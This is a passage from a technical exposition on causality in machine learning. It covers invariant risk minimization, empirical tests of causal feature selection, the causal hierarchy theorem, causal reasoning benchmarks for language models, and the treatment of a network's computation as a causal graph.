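A small worst-case error is worth paying for only if bad cases are likely enough. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, illustrate this with simulated data, of which the following is a simple version:

y = x + s·r + noise

Let x, r and the noise be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The feature x is a cause of y, while r is only statistically associated with y, and s is the strength and direction of that association in a given domain. For example, y might have a hidden cause that equals r in the training domain and −r in the new one. If r were a direct cause, changing s would change the mechanism for y and break the second assumption.

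In training, s = 1, so a model with both features learns to predict x + r, and a model with only the cause learns to predict x. In the new domain, the first model's error is (s − 1)r + noise and the second's is s·r + noise, so their mean squared errors are (s − 1)² + 1 and s² + 1.

| s in the new domain | Error using x alone | Error using x and r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
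| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | 2 | 5 |

The causal model has the lower error whenever s is below 1/2. Leaving r out therefore reduces the error only if the association loses more than half its strength. If s could be anything between −1 and 1, a cautious designer would use x alone, because the worst error would then be 2 instead of 5. A designer who expects s to stay near 1 should use both x and r.

### Invariant risk minimization

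In images and text, the features are pixels or words, and nobody can simply list which of them are causes. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced a training method of the same name (IRM) that uses differences between domains to find stable cues. Ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimization, pools all the data and discards these differences.

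In the bird photos, the probability of a waterbird given a water background fell from 0.86 to 0.66 when the photographers changed their habits, so no single predicted probability for water backgrounds is best for both sets of photos. If the bird's shape predicts the species equally well in both sets, a single classifier based on shape can be best for both.

IRM splits the model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns those features into a prediction. With Rₑ for the average loss in training domain e, the problem is:

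minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), subject to w being the best classifier on top of Φ in every training domain

Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with one cause and one effect of Y. The cause X₁ has variance σ², Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and the effect X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. In a domain with σ² = 10, the best linear predictor gives X₁ a weight of 0.09 and X₂ a weight of 0.91. With σ² = 20, the best weights are 0.05 and 0.95. When X₁ is the only input, its best weight is 1 in both domains, so a useful linear model that meets the constraint has to drop X₂.

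Using X₁ alone raises the mean squared error in the first domain from 0.91 to 10, but the benefit comes when someone intervenes on X₂. If an intervention fixed X₂ at 0, the predictor fitted to both features would have an error of 18.3, compared with 10 for X₁ alone. Fixing X₂ at ever larger values would raise that predictor's error without limit.

The constrained problem is hard to solve, because checking the constraint means finding the best classifier again for every candidate representation. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty:

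minimise Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) in w, at w = 1)²]

Here Φ is the whole model and w is a single number that multiplies its output. If scaling the output would improve the fit in some domain, the slope there is not zero, which adds a penalty. The constant λ sets how much stability matters relative to accuracy.

To test IRMv1, Arjovsky and colleagues coloured a standard set of handwritten digits. They labelled each image by whether its digit was below 5, then flipped the label at random in 25% of cases, so a model that read every digit correctly would score 75%. The colour agreed with the label in 80% of images in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training domains and 17.1% in the test domain. IRMv1 reached 70.8% and 66.9%, not far below a model given only grey images (73.5% and 73.0%).

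### Where invariant risk minimization fails

Two domains were enough for the coloured digits, but the digits had only one strong unstable cue. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and others vary by domain. In the linear case, IRM recovers the ideal invariant predictor if there are more training domains than varying features. Otherwise it relies on some of the varying features, and a predictor that uses only varying features can have a lower training loss than the ideal one. Roughly, each domain rules out one combination of varying features, so with few domains some combinations still look stable. Most datasets have only a few domains, which is probably too few for images because they have so many features.

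The non-linear case is worse, because a flexible model can behave differently in different regions of the input. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that nearly matches the ideal one on the training domains and incurs almost no penalty. On sufficiently different data, it behaves like a model trained in the ordinary way. If the unstable correlations reverse there, its accuracy is close to zero.

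IRMv1 is also limited because its penalty only approximates the original constraint. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that IRMv1 failed on variants of the coloured digits, most clearly when colour was the stable cue and the digit was unstable.

Even where the method works, it selects cues for their stability, and a stable cue need not be a cause, as the link between moonlight and tides showed. The method's name and its origins in causal theory are therefore not evidence that the cues it finds are causes. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) argues that stable predictors are still worth looking for when nobody can establish a causal reading, for example because interventions affected both the features and the label.

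### A test on sixteen tables

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, ran the largest direct test of the theory's practical value. They used 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with tabular data from several domains.

They sorted the features by hand, using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner. The diabetes task, in which the domains were racial groups, shows how the sorting worked:

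| Group | Rule for including a feature | Examples for diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly affects the label, and the reverse is hard to argue | Education, past smoking, sex, marital status |
| Arguably causal | All the causal features, plus those that plausibly affect the label or that influence it in both directions | Obesity, diet, exercise, current smoking |
| Anti-causal | The label almost certainly affects the feature, and the reverse is hard to argue | High blood pressure, heart disease, health insurance |

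For each set of features, they trained many kinds of model, including decision-tree ensembles and neural networks, and selected among them using data from the training domains. They trained about 42,000 models for the main results.

In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the highest accuracy both inside and outside the training domains, allowing for statistical error. Models that used the arguably causal features came second, also in all 16. Models that used the strictly causal features came last and often did little more than predict the most common label.

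The causal features rarely made up for their lower accuracy with a smaller drop in a new domain. They had the smaller drop in only one of the 16 tasks, hospital mortality, where the model simply predicted the majority label. In 7 tasks, the drop was significantly smaller with all the features than with the causal ones. The drop with all the features was indistinguishable from the drop with the arguably causal ones in 15 tasks.

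Under the theory, anti-causal features should be the riskiest, since an intervention on them breaks their link to the label. In the five tasks that had such features, the features alone predicted no better than a constant guess within the training domains, and in two of those tasks they did extremely badly in new domains. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks.

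Specialised methods did not help either. Eight tasks had enough training domains to run IRM and its relatives, and none of these methods beat a standard model with the arguably causal features. Algorithms that infer causes from data usually found none. One algorithm listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it is closer to a result.

Nastl and Hardt also drew 500 random subsets of features for each task to see whether any did clearly better than the full set. Some did, but only in the task of predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. The subsets that did better in the new domain all left out the skill that the question tested. That skill surely affects whether the student gets the answer right, so dropping a cause improved the predictions in this task.

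Nastl and Hardt write that "our findings don't contradict the theory" and conclude that the theorem's assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs. The strictly causal feature sets were certainly incomplete. For two intensive-care tasks, they contained 5 of 7,491 features, far fewer than the direct causes of a patient's death. The larger, arguably causal sets are a fairer test, but they did not perform best either.

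The mechanism may also differ between domains. Nastl and Hardt cite research finding that smaller classes improved learning in Tennessee but much less in California. In other cases, limiting a model to causal features may be unnecessary. If two domains differ only in how common each combination of features is, the same classifier is best for both, and a model that uses all the features can learn it.

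Other studies report similar results. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) reports that a model trained on younger patients using only causal variables stayed accurate for patients aged 76 and over, but a version with all the variables did even better. *CAFE* (2026) describes a method that builds new features from census data, using an approximate causal structure as a loose guide. It kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its performance when the test data came from a different state or a later year. In two of the three tests, a competing method based on correlations did worse than using the unprocessed features. Causal knowledge may therefore be more useful as a guide to building features than as a rule for excluding them.

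### Why the causal features lost

Researchers who replied to Nastl and Hardt mostly accept the results but disagree about the reason for them. Machlanski and colleagues looked at three of the tasks in which the causal features had lost by the widest margins: income, public health coverage and voting. Using Nastl and Hardt's plots, they compared how much each feature's relation to the label changed between domains. This relation had changed the most for many of the features labelled causal, such as birthplace and race in the income task, and little or not at all for many of the others.

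Machlanski and colleagues infer that either the causal labels were wrong or there were hidden confounders. In terms of the example above, s stayed near 1 for the non-causal features, so a model that used them was bound to predict better. This explains the results in those three tasks, but a feature's causal status was still a poor guide to its stability, and someone choosing features in advance would have done better to keep them all.

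In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) blame hidden confounders whose distribution differs between domains. Suppose y = x − 2u plus noise, where the hidden variable u also raises x. Let u be 0 throughout one state and 10 throughout another, and let x equal u plus noise. Within each state, y rises with x. But the points cluster around x = 0, y = 0 in the first state and x = 10, y = −10 in the second, so a line through the pooled data slopes downwards. A model that uses only x therefore learns that y falls as x rises, even though x causes y to rise. In a simulation of this kind, Reddy and colleagues found that IRM made a similar mistake.

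Features that have no effect on y can still help by revealing something about u. On Reddy and colleagues' benchmark tasks, XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, had an average accuracy in new domains of 69.9% with the causal features, 76.7% with the arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all features. A simple neural network averaged 73.8% with the arguably causal features and 73.3% with all of them. Most of the gain came from including the arguably causal features, and the clearly non-causal ones added little on average. These models used randomly chosen settings, so tuning could change the small differences.

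The evidence that hidden confounders are responsible is less direct. Reddy and colleagues show that the relation between features and label differs across domains in all eight tasks they measured. Shifting confounders would produce this pattern, but so would a change in the mechanism. In their example, eligibility rules for food stamps differ between American states. The rules could be treated as an unrecorded variable or as a different function from income to food stamps. The data would look the same in both cases, and both violate an assumption of the theorem.

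Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, make the role of missing causes precise with an example in which Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise but, of the two causes, only C₂ is recorded. A third variable, X = C₁ − C₂ + noise, does not affect Y but contains information about C₁, which makes it a *proxy* for the missing cause. All the causes and noise terms are independent with variance 1 and, initially, mean 0.

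The best predictor from C₂ alone is C₂ itself, with an error of 2. Adding the proxy gives (3C₂ + X)/2, with an error of 1.5. What happens in a new domain depends on which variable has shifted:

| Change in the new domain | Error using C₂ alone | Error using C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Mean of the hidden cause C₁ rises by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Extra noise of variance 4 in the proxy X | 2 | 2.5 |

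The second row shows how non-causal features can reduce the drop in accuracy as well as raise its starting level. The mechanism for Y is unchanged, but the hidden cause has shifted, and the predictor that uses only the recorded cause cannot detect this. The proxy reflects half of the shift. In the third row, extra noise has made the proxy unreliable, and the causal predictor is more accurate, as it would be whenever the variance of that noise exceeded 2.

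No fixed choice of features is best for both kinds of shift, so Zuo and Wang choose features separately for each domain. Extra noise in X raises its variance and weakens its correlation with C₂, and both changes are measurable without labels. Their method uses many training domains to learn which changes like these mean that a proxy has stopped working. It predicted better than fixed sets of features in simulations and two applications, although the gains on census income data were small. It cannot work when a harmless shift and a harmful one change the features in the same way.

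### Text shortcuts that reverse

Discarding unstable cues helped little on the tables, because few of the useful ones stopped being predictive. In November 2026, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues created the opposite situation in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. They compared IRM with ordinary training on text in which they controlled the shortcut. The models predicted whether readers found a book review helpful, the topic of a news article, and whether a film was a thriller or a romance. For each task, the researchers created a shortcut in three ways, through a common cause, through the label and through selection.

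Each of the nine combinations had two training domains. The shortcut predicted the label in both, but more strongly in one. For two of the three kinds, it agreed with the label in 70% of cases in one domain and 90% in the other. On test data where the correlation was reversed, IRM was more accurate than ordinary training in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. The largest gain was on film genres with a cue that the label produced, where accuracy rose from 14.7% to 72.8%. On data like the training set, IRM was less accurate in all nine, by 2.2 to 11.7 points.

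The gain depended on how much the shortcut's strength varied between the two training domains. When the strength was the same in both, IRM had no difference to use and behaved like ordinary training. As the difference grew, IRM's accuracy on the reversed data tended to rise. This helps to explain earlier results that Grunenwald and colleagues review. IRM brought little benefit when researchers treated the natural genres of the MNLI sentence pairs as domains, but it did better when they built domains that differed in a known bias.

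Grunenwald and colleagues also tested a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession in 397,000 short biographies. They chose ten pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse, and resampled the biographies so that gender matched the stereotype in 99% of them in one training domain and 80% in the other. With the stereotype reversed at test time, average accuracy was 43.4% for ordinary training and 78.8% for IRM. The gain was larger for professions with similar biographies (28.3% to 72.3%) than for dissimilar ones (58.4% to 85.3%), probably because models rely more on gender when the rest of the text is less informative.

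These results are strong, but the test conditions were favourable. The researchers knew what the shortcut was, varied its strength between the training domains and then reversed it completely. They also trained only a final linear layer on a fixed language model, DistilBERT, and so avoided the flexible models for which Rosenfeld and colleagues proved the worst failures.

The last experiment used actors' names as the cue, which may already have had meaning for the language model. The researchers inserted names into 5% of a set of film reviews, with Morgan Freeman mostly in positive reviews and Adam Sandler mostly in negative ones. After ordinary training, accuracy was 87.0% when the name matched the review's sentiment and 57.4% when it was misleading. With IRM and a strong penalty (λ = 100), these figures were 72.6% and 67.1%, but accuracy on the original reviews, without inserted names, fell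 from 75.9% to 71.6%. A weaker penalty (λ = 10) slightly raised average accuracy across the three kinds of review, from 73.9% to 74.5%, but misleading names still lowered accuracy by 14.6 points, compared with 18.6 after ordinary training and 4.9 with the strong penalty.

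## Can a model learn causes from data in which nothing was manipulated?

Invariant risk minimization could not detect a shortcut that was equally strong in both training domains. The first section showed that different causal graphs can fit the same observations, and the causal hierarchy theorem extends this to a general limit on learning from data in which nobody intervened. A model can still learn the right mechanisms, but the observed frequencies alone are not enough to identify them.

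### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the limit with two models of a treatment and recovery from an illness. Behind each patient are two fair coin flips that nobody records. In the first model, one coin decides whether the patient gets the treatment and the other decides whether the patient recovers, so the treatment does nothing. In the second model, patients get the treatment when their two coins match, and the treatment helps some of them:

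| First coin | Second coin | Treated | Recovers | Would recover if treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | yes | yes | yes |
| Heads | Tails | no | yes | yes |
| Tails | Heads | no | no | yes |
| Tails | Tails | yes | no | no |

The treatment would save the patients in the third row, but they never get it because their coins don't match. In both models, each of the four combinations of treatment and recovery makes up a quarter of the records. Yet P(recovery | do(treatment)) is 1/2 in the first model and 3/4 in the second.

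A network that learns to predict recovery from treatment reaches its lowest possible loss, 0.69, by outputting 0.5 for everyone, whichever model produced the records. For any other loss that averages over the records, including the loss for generating whole records from scratch, the best output is also the same whichever model produced them, because the loss depends only on how often each combination of values occurs.

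Information at one of Pearl's three levels almost never determines the answers to all questions at a higher level, and information at the lowest level, association, never does so for the second, intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues show that every structural causal model has a rival with the same observed frequencies but a different answer to some interventional question. If some recorded variable affects another in the original model, the rival can have a single hidden variable that sets all the recorded ones, with no effects among them. If no recorded variable affects another, the rival adds an effect that can't be detected from the frequencies, as the second model does here.

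The theorem describes what can be concluded from the data without causal assumptions. It does not imply that a model will learn the wrong solution. When several solutions have the same loss, the one a network learns depends on which is easier to reach in training.

### When longer training removes a shortcut

Xu, Zeng and Paisley (2026), in *Intervention, Not Shared Latents*, measured how close to a tie the data have to be before this matters. They studied programs that generate sound for video. A falling cup makes a noise because it hits the floor, but if cups in the training videos always look a certain way, a program can generate the sound based on the cup's appearance instead of its fall.

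The main experiment used synthetic lists of numbers instead of video, so that every cause was known. Each example had one of eight events and one of eight appearances. The sound depended on the event and its distance, never on the appearance. In training, the appearance was forced to match the event with a set probability and was otherwise random. At test time it was always random. The table gives the test error of an ordinary network after different amounts of training, with one column for each probability of a forced match.

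| Length of training | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 steps | 0.0033 | 0.0099 | 0.0519 | 0.1046 |
| 1,500 steps | 0.0018 | 0.0028 | 0.0216 | 0.1131 |
| 6,000 steps | 0.0010 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 | 0.1320 |

At 0.99, only about one training example in 114 broke the pattern, because a random appearance sometimes fits it. A network that relies on the appearance gets those few examples wrong, so its training loss is slightly higher than that of a network that relies on the event. Given enough steps, this difference was enough for training to produce a network that relies on the event. By 6,000 steps the error was close to the noise in the sounds, about 0.0009.

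When the appearance matched the event perfectly, more training increased the error. Xu and colleagues prove that in this case a predictor that uses only the appearance has the same training loss as one that uses only the event. Making the network 400 times larger did not reduce the error, which went from 0.173 to 0.184.

The network took the shortcut because it was easier. Xu and colleagues had deliberately made the event's signal weaker than the appearance's. When they strengthened it and kept appearance perfectly matched to the event, the test error fell steadily from 0.26 to 0.003. They found the same pattern with moving handwritten digits, where the event was the direction of motion and colour matched it perfectly in training. After the colours changed, the network identified the direction every time if the movements were large and clean, but its accuracy was 21% if they were small and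 noisy, not far above the 12.5% expected from guessing.

A network can therefore learn the cause from data that do not distinguish it from a spurious cue, if the cause is easier to learn. This is a matter of luck, because the designer cannot tell from the training loss which cue the network learned. The threshold near 0.99 is specific to this artificial set-up, and it could be lower in a real dataset with fewer examples or a subtler event.

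Where appearance had matched the event perfectly, randomising it while keeping the event and its sound reduced the error to about 0.001. But this adds manipulated data and requires knowing what to randomise. When four appearance features each matched the event perfectly, randomising three still left the fourth as a complete shortcut.

### Domains as accidental experiments

Even unplanned differences between domains can partly substitute for an intervention. The bird photos, for example, fitted both a common-cause graph and a chain. Suppose a second region differs only in having many more ponds behind its fields, so half the photos taken on land show water, instead of 5%.

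Only the mechanism that produces the background has changed under the common-cause graph, whereas two mechanisms have changed under the chain. The share of water backgrounds has risen from 0.5 to 0.725, and the probability of a water habitat given a water background has fallen from 0.95 to 0.66. If mechanisms usually change one at a time, the common-cause graph is the better explanation. This premise is a causal assumption, but a weaker one than specifying the graph.

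Whether the new region separates the graphs depends on what changes there and by how much. If the background there showed water in 70% of pictures taken at water and 30% of those taken on land, each graph would need only one changed mechanism, so the region would not separate them.

### What a robust agent must have learned

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked what a system must know to cope with many changes. Their "agent" is anything that makes decisions based on observations, including a classifier that chooses a label. Its *regret* is how far its expected payoff falls below that of the best possible decision rule.

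The changes are local interventions, which fix, shift or flip a variable regardless of the values of other variables, and mixtures, which select at random among several interventions. The agent knows which mixture is in force. If its decisions are optimal under every mixture, those decisions alone determine the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that affect the payoff. If its regret never exceeds a small amount δ, they determine an approximate model, which has errors that grow in proportion to δ and may omit some weak arrows.

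An agent's decisions can reveal a mechanism, as the bird photos show. Suppose an agent bets on the type of bird without seeing the picture and wins one point if it is right. With probability q, somebody moves the shoot to water, and otherwise they put a landbird in the frame. The probability of a waterbird is then 0.9q, so the best policy is to switch from "landbird" to "waterbird" when q passes 0.5/0.9 = 0.556. An observer who sees the agent switch at 0.556, but sees none of the photos, can calculate that the probability of a waterbird at water is 0.9.

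With a regret of up to 0.02, the switch could come anywhere between 0.544 and 0.567, and the observer's estimate would be between 0.88 and 0.92. The observer could also learn that the background has no effect, because the agent's best bets are the same whether an editor pastes in a lake or a field. The general proof uses such switching points to recover the whole graph.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

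- The agent performs well under local interventions on every variable in the environment, including variables it cannot observe.
- Its decision does not change the variables that determine the payoff.
- The best decision depends on the environment's probabilities, so there is something to adapt to.
- The variables include all common causes, and the probabilities do not take exceptional values at which an effect cancels out.

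The first assumption is very demanding. Richens and Everitt compare it to what people expect of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already had some treatment. The doctor must work out, without trial and error, how the treatment changes the diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms. The models in the previous section's sixteen-table study only had to work in a few new states or hospitals, and they could do so with non-causal features, which is compatible with the theorem. The second assumption excludes most agents that act repeatedly on their surroundings, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to them.

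The theorem also doesn't show that training produces such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data do not identify the causal model, no method can turn those data into an agent this robust, so the hierarchy theorem still applies as a limit on robustness. Their theorem shows that an observer could reconstruct a causal model from the agent's decisions, not that the agent contains one. An enormous table listing the right decision for every mixture would also meet the theorem's conditions.

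### Learning to experiment by reading about experiments

The training data of a language model include reports of many interventions made by people. Scientific papers report trials, and programmers describe what happened when they changed a line of code. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, distinguish passive data, which the learner did not produce, from observational data, in which nobody intervened. Trial results are passive data for a model that reads about them, but they are still interventional.

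Their experiments tested whether a learner could learn from such data how to experiment, as well as what the experiments had found. Each episode had a new causal graph over five variables, A to E. An expert program intervened on each variable in turn. It was then told to make one variable as large as possible, and it chose the best intervention for doing so. A neural network learned only to imitate the expert's recorded actions.

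In the training episodes, the variable D never influenced the variable E, directly or indirectly. In the test episodes, D was the strongest influence on E, and the network had to run its own experiments and then raise E. It earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched four simpler rules, two of which used only correlations. In a version with ten variables, a signal marked five as relevant, and the network experimented on exactly those five, even when that combination had never appeared in training.

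The network still had to intervene at test time, and follow-up experiments showed that watching the variables was not enough. It had passively learned a procedure for finding causes, which was possible because the first half of the expert's behaviour was a fixed routine that worked on any graph, and the second half followed from the results.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. The model had to experiment to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. Its prompt contained four worked examples, in which the answer was always one of the same two properties. The model could generalise to the third property only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The experiments used small, tidy problems and an expert that never made mistakes, so they show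 that such learning is possible, but not how much of it happens in ordinary training.

A model that acts can also produce its own evidence. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) counts an action as do(X = x) when the agent's control signal sets X independently of X's usual causes. A program that changes a database entry on a fixed schedule meets this condition, but one that raises a dose whenever a patient looks better does not, because the patient's health then affects both the dose and the outcome. According to Chang and Geng, rephrasing a question to the same language model also fails the condition, because the process being studied is then carrying out the intervention.

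Rewarding a model for correct answers does not guarantee that it uses such evidence properly. If one chain of reasoning confuses correlation with cause and another does not, but both reach the same answer, they get the same reward. This matters only when the two kinds of reasoning rarely lead to different answers on the training tasks. Chang and Geng's tests suggest that telling a model its answer is wrong also gives it little help in correcting it. GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, judged 96.3% of 1,360 causal scenarios correctly. When told only that its answer was wrong, it corrected 24.5% of its roughly 50 errors, compared with 77.6% after a critique that named the causal mistake.

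### Causal parrots

Language models often answer causal questions correctly, which may seem to contradict the hierarchy theorem. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) attributes these answers to causal statements in the training text. Someone who measures temperature at different altitudes has to infer from the numbers that altitude affects temperature, whereas an encyclopedia states it. A model that predicts words can learn that statement as it learns any other regularity in the text.

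Zečević and colleagues call such regularities "correlations of causal facts". They formalise the idea with a *meta* structural causal model, whose variables can be causal facts about other structural causal models. A model learns only an association when it learns which statement usually follows a question, but the statement answers a question about intervention. This does not contradict the theorem, which only requires causal assumptions to come from somewhere, and here they come from the people who wrote the text. They conclude that language models recite causal knowledge without having it. They add that a model which learns this way will pick up false statements along with true ones, which would explain why only some of its answers are right.

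This account convincingly explains how a text predictor could know that altitude affects temperature, but it is less convincing as a reason to deny that the predictor knows it. Most people also learned that fact from a book or a teacher, and under Zečević and colleagues' own definition, a model is causal with respect to a question if it gives the right interventional fact, whatever its source. The more substantial claim is that language models can only recite. Lampinen and colleagues reply that this should not be assumed, since their networks used causal links that were absent from the training data.

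Determining whether a particular language model has learned causes requires asking it about systems that no text describes. It also requires testing three abilities separately: stating a known causal fact, inferring an unknown one from given evidence, and deciding what evidence to collect and acting on the result. A model that only repeats its training text could do the first but should fail at the other two.

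### Inferring causes from a description

Two tests from 2023, Corr2Cause and CLadder, are meant to measure the second ability. Each Corr2Cause question lists which variables are correlated and which are independent, and the model must decide whether a causal claim follows. Suppose A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. If there are no hidden causes and no effects that exactly cancel out, A must cause C, because this pattern arises only when C is an effect of both A and B. The letters have no meaning, so the model can't answer by recalling facts.

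CLadder describes a causal graph and some probabilities in words, then asks a yes-or-no question at one of Pearl's three levels. A similar item might describe a treatment that directly affects recovery, with nothing affecting both the treatment and recovery. If 40% of untreated patients and 70% of treated patients recover, will giving the treatment increase the chance of recovery? The answer is yes, but if the graph had included a confounder, the solver would first have had to adjust for it. Some versions replace the nouns with invented words.

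GPT-4 scored 64% on CLadder in 2023, and current reasoning models regularly exceed 90%. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) examined how well these scores measure causal reasoning and found that many of the questions about average effects can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities and checking for the word "increase" or "decrease". A random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, reached 87% accuracy across all question types using only such superficial features.

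They then deleted the causal graph and the background conditions from the questions. Without these, formal causal reasoning cannot give a unique answer, yet the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. CLadder can generate new questions, which should prevent memorisation, but these share their templates with thousands already online. When Clarke and colleagues trained four smaller models on 16,000 examples, the accuracy of all four rose from between 52% and 64% to above 94%.

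Clarke and colleagues think the leading models have most likely learned the templates. The deletion test doesn't quite establish this, because a person who reads that 40% of untreated and 70% of treated patients recover, with no mention of a confounder, would also guess that the treatment helps. The result does show that high scores on CLadder are very weak evidence of causal reasoning. It also shows a weakness in tests that use invented words, on which models had scored about as well as with ordinary nouns. Invented words keep models from using recalled facts about the variables, but models can still rely on the template.

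Less formulaic tests give lower or more uneven results. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked models to write out the long-range consequences of a counterfactual premise. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 64.6 and 59.1, well short of full marks. *CCRV-Bench* (2026) found that models were more reliable at identifying a causal relation shown in an image than at predicting what would follow from it. Newer models are not always better. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 0.20 on one measure of counterfactual judgement, while the older GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.75.

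### Choosing the experiment

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find causes and act on them in systems where remembered facts are of little use. Each task describes a production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, with realistic names and units. The system follows a structural causal model in which each control's causal role was assigned at random. Output has dropped, and the agent has 15 experiments to find out which of about 25 controls will restore it.

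To succeed, a model had to recommend a fix that recovered at least 90% of the possible improvement and give a largely correct account of the causes. GPT-6 Astra did both in 43% of the systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with downloadable weights stayed below 4%.

These low scores do not come from a general inability to use causal evidence. In a companion test, the question specified which effect to look for, and the agent only had to request data and interpret them. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 98% of the test's yes-or-no questions correctly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 96%. GPT-6 Astra, the best at repairs, answered only 62% correctly, so the two tests rank the models differently.

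Some causal structures were much harder than others. The table shows how often each model's fix worked, whether or not its explanation was correct.

| Hidden structure | What a working fix requires | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cause that only one setting can reach | Finding that setting and its dose | 83% | 61% | 65% |
| Records filtered by a selection process | Comparing interventions instead of records | 56% | 50% | 58% |
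| Confounding that reverses the observed direction | Moving a control the "wrong" way | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| Two independent causes | Fixing both | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| Treatment that helps one subgroup and harms another | A separate policy for each subgroup, plus a second fix | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The figures for the two GPT models come from six systems per structure, with three runs each, so small differences between them mean little. But pure recitation does not easily explain the second and third rows. The best models found a working fix about half the time in those systems, even though the records pointed to the wrong fix and the names of the controls were not a reliable guide.

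Chen and colleagues traced each investigation to see where it failed. Most models with downloadable weights tested a control that mattered, by itself, in fewer than half of the systems. The strongest models usually tested the right controls but often missed the dose or combination that worked. Once an agent had run an experiment in which the fix worked, it almost always recommended that fix, so most failures came from the choice of experiments.

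## Why can a network's computation be treated as a causal graph?

Changing a cue in the input shows whether the cue affects a model's answer, but not which internal pathway carries the effect. Finding that pathway requires a causal graph of the network itself. In biology or economics, establishing such a graph can take years. For a neural network, the graph is already known, because the program that runs the network specifies how to compute each number from earlier numbers.

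### From operations to arrows

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, argue that the computation graph simply is the causal graph. Each part of a structural causal model has a counterpart in the network:

- The input plays the role of the outside factors U.
- The activations and outputs are the variables.
- The operations in each layer are the functions that compute each variable from its direct causes.
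- Overwriting an activation h with a value c is the intervention do(h = c).

If the program uses h to compute k, there is an arrow from h to k. The graph has no loops, since each layer uses only earlier results. In most language models, the activations at one word can also depend on earlier words but not later ones. If a network includes random steps, the random draws are additional outside factors.

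Overwriting an activation meets Woodward's four conditions for an intervention. The new value replaces whatever the earlier layers would have produced. The program changes nothing else directly, the experimenter's choice of value affects the output only through that activation, and activations that do not depend on the overwritten one keep their values.

Pearl's rules for calculating the effects of interventions also require modularity, as *Causality in the human niche* (2025) notes. A network is modular at the level of single operations, because overwriting a number does not change the weights that later layers apply to it.

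None of this implies that the network has learned about causes in the world, and McGrath and colleagues make no such claim.

### Advantages over other sciences

McGrath and colleagues say that causal analysis of networks poses almost the opposite difficulties from causal analysis in other settings. The researcher knows the true causal model down to each parameter, can read every variable at once, and can run long series of interventions quickly.

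Researchers can also repeat a run exactly. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that this lets them measure counterfactuals for a single case, which isn't possible in a medical trial. They can pass the same sentence through the same weights twice, changing one activation the second time. Any difference in the output is the effect of that change on that sentence.

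Finally, the recorded computation includes every common cause of the activations within it. Two activations often correlate because both depend on an earlier one, which is also in the graph. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses some requests. Activations in one layer may predict refusal only because an earlier layer encodes another concept that affects both those activations and refusal. Overwriting the later layer's activations tests whether they affect refusal themselves.

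Joshi and colleagues nevertheless consider counterfactual claims about language models largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too strong for claims about a particular activation on a particular prompt, since anyone with the weights can overwrite the activation and observe the effect. Their worry is reasonable for claims about a concept such as harmfulness, when nobody knows exactly which activations to overwrite.

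### Total, direct and indirect effects

A *mediator* is a variable on a path from a cause to its effect. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) uses the example of a drug that gives some patients a headache. These patients take aspirin for the headache, and the aspirin also affects their recovery. The drug therefore affects recovery both directly and indirectly, through aspirin.

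Let Y(x, m) be the outcome when the cause is x and the mediator is m, and let M(x) be the value that the mediator takes by itself when the cause is x. When x goes from 0 to 1, the effects are:

- Total effect: Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))
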